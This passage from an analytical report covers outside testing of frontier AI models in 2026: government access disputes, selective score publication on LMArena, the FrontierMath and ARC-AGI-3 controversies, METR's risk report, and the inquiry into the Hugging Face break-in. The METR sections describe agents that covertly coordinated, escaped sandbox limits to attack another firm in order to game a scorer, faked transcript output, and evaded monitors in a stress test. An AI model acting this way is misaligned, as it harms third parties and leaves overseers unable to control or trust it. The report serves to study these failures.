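The dispute over wider access ended quickly. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The next day Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

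Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption began at its launch on 1 September and may have continued. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan did not list all the models under evaluation. He also did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was one of them.

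OpenAI continued to cooperate. It said in December that UK AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's November release. The institute planned to try other companies' models on Zero Energy, but its December results covered only OpenAI's. The public evidence therefore shows that Britain had early access again by the end of 2026, though not that it had everything Anthropic had given it before September.

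CAISI was in a weaker state. It had taken another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press story from November, republished by HeadTopics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, the government had hired a director and dismissed them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months.

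Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions, so the claim rests on the two officials' accounts. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

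In October the centre did help the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency write guidance on handling incidents in which AI agents act without instructions, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But the public cannot learn from guidance for developers how any particular model performed, and Congress had been asking since August why the centre's reports on model performance had stopped.

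The rules for American testing were not public either. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the testing measures or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished some weeks later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In a separate voluntary accord, six technology companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor model safety, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

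### The home government's say

A tester outside the developer's country may now need permission from both the developer and that country's government. The government requirement can affect private evaluators as well as state institutes. If no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, even a British firm on excellent terms with Anthropic could not have tested it from Britain.

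The American case for going first has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in software may find them in US government systems, and officials would want time to fix them before more people can use the model. Each additional organisation that holds a version without safeguards also adds some risk of theft or accident. UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5 shows that even a capable and careful institute can have such an accident.

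When governments test a model one after the other, the second may have too little time. Suppose a developer makes a model available ten working days before release, and US agencies use the first six. UK AISI would have four days left, too few for some of the long or repeated tests that make its results useful. The developer could avoid this by giving access earlier or releasing the model later, or both governments could test at the same time, as they did with o1 in 2024.

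The order also affects what the public learns. UK AISI published its findings on Astra in September and December, while CAISSI had stopped reporting how particular models performed. If the American review of a model replaced the British one, readers might have only the developer's account of it. The US government also wants its companies to succeed abroad, so it is not a neutral judge of which findings foreigners should see. Britain has its own interests, including a wish to lead international work on AI safety, but it has no major developer to protect.

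One way for Britain to depend less on developers' permission is to test models with published weights. UK AISI and CAISI did this together in July 2026 with Kimi K3, and found it less capable in cybersecurity than the leading closed American models. UK AISI estimates that other recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open models would therefore give Britain a late and approximate idea of what closed models could do, but no information about a specific closed model's behaviour or safeguards.

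Britain could also legislate. The European Union has legal powers to evaluate models, while Britain still relies on voluntary agreements. A British law might give UK AISI a right to test models sold in Britain, but it would be harder to enforce for a model that an American company offers only to American customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute put more effort into work that doesn't require early access, such as developing its free testing software, setting standards for British evaluation firms, and researching how to verify what AI systems and agents have done. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

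## Benchmarks and leaderboards: early access for those who publish scores

Government institutes mostly look for dangers, which developers rarely advertise. Benchmark makers produce scores that a developer may want to include in its launch announcement alongside its rivals' scores. This gives the developer a commercial reason to give benchmark makers early access, and a reason to care which version they test, how they test it and which results they publish.

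### Private testing on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, runs a website where anyone can type a prompt and receive replies from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better reply. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players who have not all faced each other. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is roughly:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400))

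Here *s*_A and *s*_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 percent of votes, a difference few users would notice. But scores on the leaderboard are so close that 20 points can move a model several places.

Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. LMArena tells the developer the score privately and publishes it only if the model is released. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 of these pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

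In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated who was using this option. They assembled records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private entries, they collected about 5,800 random match-ups between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included LMArena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. They found no private variants from academic labs.

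A developer with 27 variants can publish the score of whichever did best. Suppose all 27 are equally good, with the same true score *s*. Their measured scores still differ by chance, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If σ is the standard deviation of this measurement noise, the best of *n* variants will on average score:

E[best score] = *s* + σ × *m*ₙ

The multiplier *m*ₙ is the average highest value in *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27, so the best of 27 equally good variants scores about two standard deviations above its true level. For a model that wins about half its votes, σ is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives these expected gains from luck alone:

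| Variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

These figures don't account for ties or for any error in the opponents' scores. We also can't calculate from them how much Meta gained, since Singh and colleagues did not have Meta's private scores and its variants were probably not equally good.

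The researchers tried the strategy on a small scale. Most of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

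### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena correctly points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one, which in this case ranked four places above the other.

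LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the strategy and reported gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much variation the researchers chose to include in the simulation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the simulated gain came from finding a better model.

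LMArena also said that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a variant's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes collected after the release would cut the error to about 7 points. But by then the developer has already launched the model with the inflated score.

On favouritism, LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. Large companies entered more variants, it said, because they built more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including image models, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard up to March, which they said were part of their experiment. An equal right to enter variants helps a small lab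 less if it has only one model to test or doesn't know that others are testing dozens.

Developers also receive data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with published weights received under 30 percent between them. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can raise scores on this kind of benchmark, but the gain may not be as large with human voters.

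The model on a leaderboard may differ from the one released to the public, and collecting fresh votes doesn't fix that. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was a special version. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the match-ups for public review and added the version that people could download.

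### What LMArena has changed

At first, LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. That September, LMArena (2025) published broader but less specific rules, under which any model that was tested anonymously and later released is labelled "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes. The label came into use on 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

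The site has since dealt more directly with the Maverick problem. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score shortly before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Once Arena begins testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and now usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing, whereas the 2025 rules favoured those with high scores.

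Arena has not adopted the paper's two main recommendations, which were to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. As of October 2026, under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy, Arena still lets a developer test several private variants, reports their results only to that developer, and lets the developer withdraw them. The "preliminary" label means that a score may change, but readers can't tell from it whether the developer chose the score from two results or 27.

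Arena could remove the luck entirely by discarding votes cast before a model's release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from 1 July onwards. Its policy does not require discarding pre-release votes for models that developers have tested privately.

### FrontierMath and the sponsor's access

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raised concerns that OpenAI had seen the questions. The research organisation Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. In December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support at about the same time, but did not say who owned the problems or who could see them.

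That explanation came in January 2025, after a public complaint. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

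In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and described the held-out set as a safeguard that allowed independent checks. But Epoch was still finalising that set. In a comment in *bruce's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce links to a post by Epoch's Elliot Glazer as evidence that the set did not yet exist. So nobody could have used it to check o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

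OpenAI could have kept its promise and still benefited. A developer with the questions and answers can test each checkpoint on them and keep the best, adjust its harness after reading the failures, or see which branches of mathematics need more training data. Picking the best checkpoint is the same strategy as on LMArena, except that the company can do it in private with no limit on attempts. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did any of this.

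Later results are mildly reassuring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports on GPT-5 Pro's attempts at 48 especially hard problems, which OpenAI also funded. OpenAI had access to 28 of them, and Epoch held out the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-out problems (25 percent) and three of those OpenAI had access to (11 percent). If access had given the model a large advantage, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen. With only eight successes, though, the test could easily miss a small advantage, and it doesn't show how o3 got its score.

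Epoch has become much more open about the arrangement. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. In June 2026, it released a corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The page for that version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists full editorial independence over publishable work among the things the organisation considers before accepting a paid project.

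Ownership has not changed, so OpenAI can still study problems that Anthropic and Google cannot. Readers can allow for this because it has been disclosed, but they need the held-out problems to test whether it affects the scores. The score on those problems is therefore more useful than the overall score for comparing OpenAI with its rivals.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Benchmark makers also have to choose a harness, and in September 2026 that choice changed a headline result on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's set of small turn-based games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people.

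ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. These are three of the six:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

With the Standard harness, the model writes notes for itself and selects what to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). ARC Prize cannot read the preserved reasoning.

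OpenAI complained about the official harness five weeks before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh from a record of moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

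The complaint was fair, because customers who use ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool Codex get both features, so a test without them understates what the product can do. ARC Prize responds that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize treats the 62.7 percent Astra scored on it as the "apples-to-apples" figure. The 99.9 percent figure shows what Astra can do with its developer's own support. ARC Prize will report and label both kinds of result from now on.

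OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. That is true only with the Provider Adapter, since Astra missed more than a third of the possible score with the Standard harness. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

Much of the coverage compared scores from two different tests. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged that it had published the same comparison without a warning. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still an eightfold increase. Willison's launch post had already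 given both of Astra's scores, with their costs.

### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

OpenAI had set out its own view of good testing some months earlier, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026. It asks evaluators to state what their test is meant to establish and to choose the harness accordingly. To measure how capable a model is, they should use the strongest realistic setup. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, evaluators should attack them as well as a real adversary could.

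Evaluators should also look for cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance, faulty problems and answers the model has seen before, and explain how these affected the score. If performance is still improving at the largest token budget tested, they should call the result a lower bound. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

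Another useful suggestion is to report the expected cost per success. If an attack works 2 percent of the time and each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect to pay $2,500 per success. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 2 percent success rate might sound reassuring by itself.

All of this is sound method, and some of it works against OpenAI's commercial interests. A better harness raises scores on puzzles, which helps sales, but it also raises scores on dangerous cyber tasks, which can lead to restrictions on a model. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber tests with compaction.

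The advice on Codex is more convenient for OpenAI. The company wants capability evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, which is reasonable because customers use it. It also suggests Codex's open-source command-line version as a shared harness for comparing different developers' coding agents. Anyone can inspect that software, but OpenAI trains its models to work the way Codex does, and a rival's model may have been trained to work differently. OpenAI notes that switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, changed both the scores and the costs on one research benchmark. An evaluator could reduce this problem by running every model in both. Arena at least discloses the choice for some OpenAI entries on its coding leaderboard by adding "codex-harness" to their names.

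In July, OpenAI went further and advised people comparing models to rely on tests that use its recommended API settings. This is hard to reconcile with the May guidance, which says that comparisons between systems with different optimised setups should be labelled as such. By the May standard, Astra's 99.9 percent is good evidence of what the model can do, but comparing it with Sol's 7.8 percent is not a controlled comparison.

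The guidance also has little on what developers should disclose, though it covers evaluators' disclosures at length. Its recommended disclosures don't include how many variants a developer tried before choosing one, whether the developer had seen the questions, or which outside results it decided not to use. Those omissions would matter more if the guidance became an official standard, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents it as a contribution to developing such standards.

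### Whether early access is worth the selection

Without early access, readers on launch day would have only the developer's own scores. ARC Prize presumably tested Astra before launch, since its results were available that day, and its report included the less flattering score of 62.7 percent. At the listed costs, the twelve combinations of harness and reasoning effort it tested come to about $358,000, far more than most university groups could spend on one benchmark. LMArena's private tests have some value too, because they can show a developer that a new version is worse before customers get it. LMArena also argues that they give its visitors a chance to influence models still in development.

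Early access does little harm to readers if the benchmark maker chooses the test conditions in advance, publishes whatever it finds and checks the released model afterwards. ARC Prize came fairly close to this with Astra. Early access is more harmful when the developer can see several results and publish only one, as on LMArena, because readers can't correct for attempts they don't know about.

LMArena withholds private scores because it wants the public to be able to use any model it ranks and check the result. This is a fair reason not to rank an unreleased model, but LMArena could still state, beside the winner's score, how many variants the developer entered. Developers might object that the number reveals something about how they work, though it would reveal much less than the scores would. Readers could use it to apply a rough discount, such as the 22 points in the example with 27 variants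 and 1,000 votes each. Similarly, readers can take the omission of a well-known benchmark as a sign that the developer did badly on it only if they know the developer had a result to omit.

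## Investigators inside the companies: METR's risk report and the Hugging Face inquiry

A test of a model shows what one version can do under the tester's conditions, but not how many copies the developer runs for its own work, which systems those copies can reach, or whether anyone would notice them misbehaving. One company might safely use a model that would be dangerous at another with weaker monitoring. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to examine the companies. METR did this with four developers at once in early 2026, and again at OpenAI that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into another firm's systems.

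### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May 2026, after an exercise in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, and supplied non-public information, including how they used the models internally. METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, divides the subject into means (what harm AI agents could do inside a company), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get away with it).

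METR assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws, agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

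In assessing motive, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour and relied more on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and on cheating in its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

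Opportunity depended on how well the companies watched their agents. METR thought monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most capable models could not reason at length without writing it down. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. In a stress test at Anthropic, a METR researcher playing a misbehaving model got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR believed this would be very hard for current models, because a monitor that could read the researcher's planning notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

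METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

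Each company received a private report and could then approve non-public evidence, presumably before it appeared in the public version. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on negotiating the agreements, so the companies had some say over the terms from the start.

The companies may have had more influence through what they supplied than through what they removed. As in its earlier tests, METR had to take some answers on trust, such as the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. A company that kept poor records of incidents would also have had fewer to report.

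METR thinks regular assessments of a company are a much more promising approach to misalignment risks than assessments of a single model at its release. The case for regular assessments is strongest for models that a company uses internally and never releases, because release assessments would never cover them. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

### The break-in and METR's earlier conclusions

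A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

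OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they shared an internal service for installing software, which they used to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

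Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The incident fits METR's May conclusions fairly well. OpenAI had started these runs itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the full sense, but the agents coordinated for days without human knowledge or permission. Their secrecy ended soon after OpenAI began to investigate the alert of 19 July. Less reassuringly, OpenAI had opened an earlier security investigation on 5 July because agent activity had caused an outage. Rebuilding the service erased an existing message board, but the people in charge did not realise what the agents had been doing. Another OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May.

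### Six days at OpenAI

METR was already calling for outside investigations of serious incidents like this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research began work on OpenAI's premises that evening. They had planned a single two-day visit, but after they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free API credits.

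According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the three investigators the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they also received a broader set, covering agents that had interacted with the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

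They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run experiments on the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could check whether the model would behave the same way under slightly different instructions.

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question. It also set the period under study, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. According to OpenAI, agents left their first message in May and gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters on 19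 July, but the inquiry covered neither event.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had wanted such inquiries to do so. OpenAI itself reported that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and suggested that the communication had grown out of training agents to work in teams. No outsider had checked this account, which may be the most useful information for preventing another incident.

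### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. People had previously believed only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The unreleased model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

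The inquiry also gave a clearer account of the motive. The Decoder reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions, and OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" in its August post. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI also describes this mistake, but the difference in emphasis matters because hiding the benchmark's answers more carefully would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

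The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work, which were the investigators' main evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked command output. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler cases. Greenblatt (2026) writes in Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

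The investigators checked how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent writing each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the main board, although many of the transcripts had small gaps. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

### Relying on AI to read the evidence

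Three people could not have read this material in six days. Most transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. At an average of one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, one of them only after some time, and expected that others remained.

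Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

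The most serious concern is that Sol had taken part in the attack. It had cooperated with other agents in July and might do so again while reading about them in August. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages is probably about right, because it is based mostly on files that the investigators could count. Their account of why agents joined the attack depends much more on which passages Sol selected and how it summarised them. METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

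A model from another developer would have made collusion less likely. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, asked whether OpenAI had allowed the investigators to use one, and the report does not make this clear. OpenAI could reasonably have refused to send confidential transcripts to Anthropic's or Google's servers. It could have avoided that problem by letting the investigators run a model with published weights on OpenAI's own machines, though a weaker model might have made more mistakes.

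### Control over the published account

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. METR states that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI did remove some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100.

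METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and it says this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its claims and conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

Some LessWrong commenters thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI controlled redactions and future access. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. Both have a point, since OpenAI went beyond the original arrangement, but no rule required it to, and it could have stopped after the first two days.

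OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not verify its claims, so the same-day release did not amount to outside confirmation of OpenAI's account.

### The security case for limiting access

Developers have real reasons to restrict what outsiders see. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, describe seven security threats connected with outside testing and propose remedies for them:

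| Threat | What happens | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Secure environments that allow no export; session logs; rules on destroying data |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Interfaces limited to the agreed test; review of query patterns |
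| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor | No separate entry, but sandboxed fine-tuning appears under jailbreaks |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | Time-limited testing; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Security training; tools against data loss; a duty to report incidents |
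| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Multifactor authentication; hardware keys; a security check before access begins |
| Access persistence | An account stays open after the test ends | Automatic expiry; checks when an evaluator leaves |

In one of their examples, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of their other examples come from elsewhere in the software industry, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their risk ratings, which they call indicative, draw on three workshops and individual consultations, with 39 experts in all.

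They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and sending queries and seeing evaluation results as the least risky overall. But even low-risk access can give an attacker a foothold, and stolen logins or forgotten accounts make every other threat worse. The study had Google's support, but it recommends matching the protections to each kind of test rather than keeping evaluators out or imposing a blanket restriction.

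The Hugging Face inquiry already used some of these protections. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for limited periods, and OpenAI chose which data to supply. Under those conditions, OpenAI let them read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so deep access was compatible with tight security for at least this kind of work.

### Evaluators' own secrets

Evaluators also have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict with sets. Let *P*_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let *P*_E and *R*_M be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

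*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅

For example, an evaluator may need to know what was in the training data, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer may want to watch the test to check that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits, but it would then see the test questions and could later train on them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine's controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

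They argue that most remedies protect only the developer. Keeping everything on the developer's servers prevents leaks of the weights, but it also lets the developer see what the evaluator does. The developer can promise not to log the evaluator's requests, but that promise may be impossible to verify. They attribute this imbalance partly to bargaining power, since testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to be tested.

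They suggest a trusted intermediary that could see both sides, cryptographic proofs, or secure areas on computer chips where neither side can read the other's data. None was ready for general use. An early demonstration of the chip approach could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. An intermediary needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control.

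METR's inquiry had a mild form of this problem. The investigators used OpenAI's models for their analysis, so OpenAI could in principle have seen which leads they were following, though there is no evidence that it looked. The risk was also smaller than with a benchmark, because the investigators had no secret test questions. It would be greater in an inquiry into whether the company itself had broken its rules.

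### Tests that reached real systems

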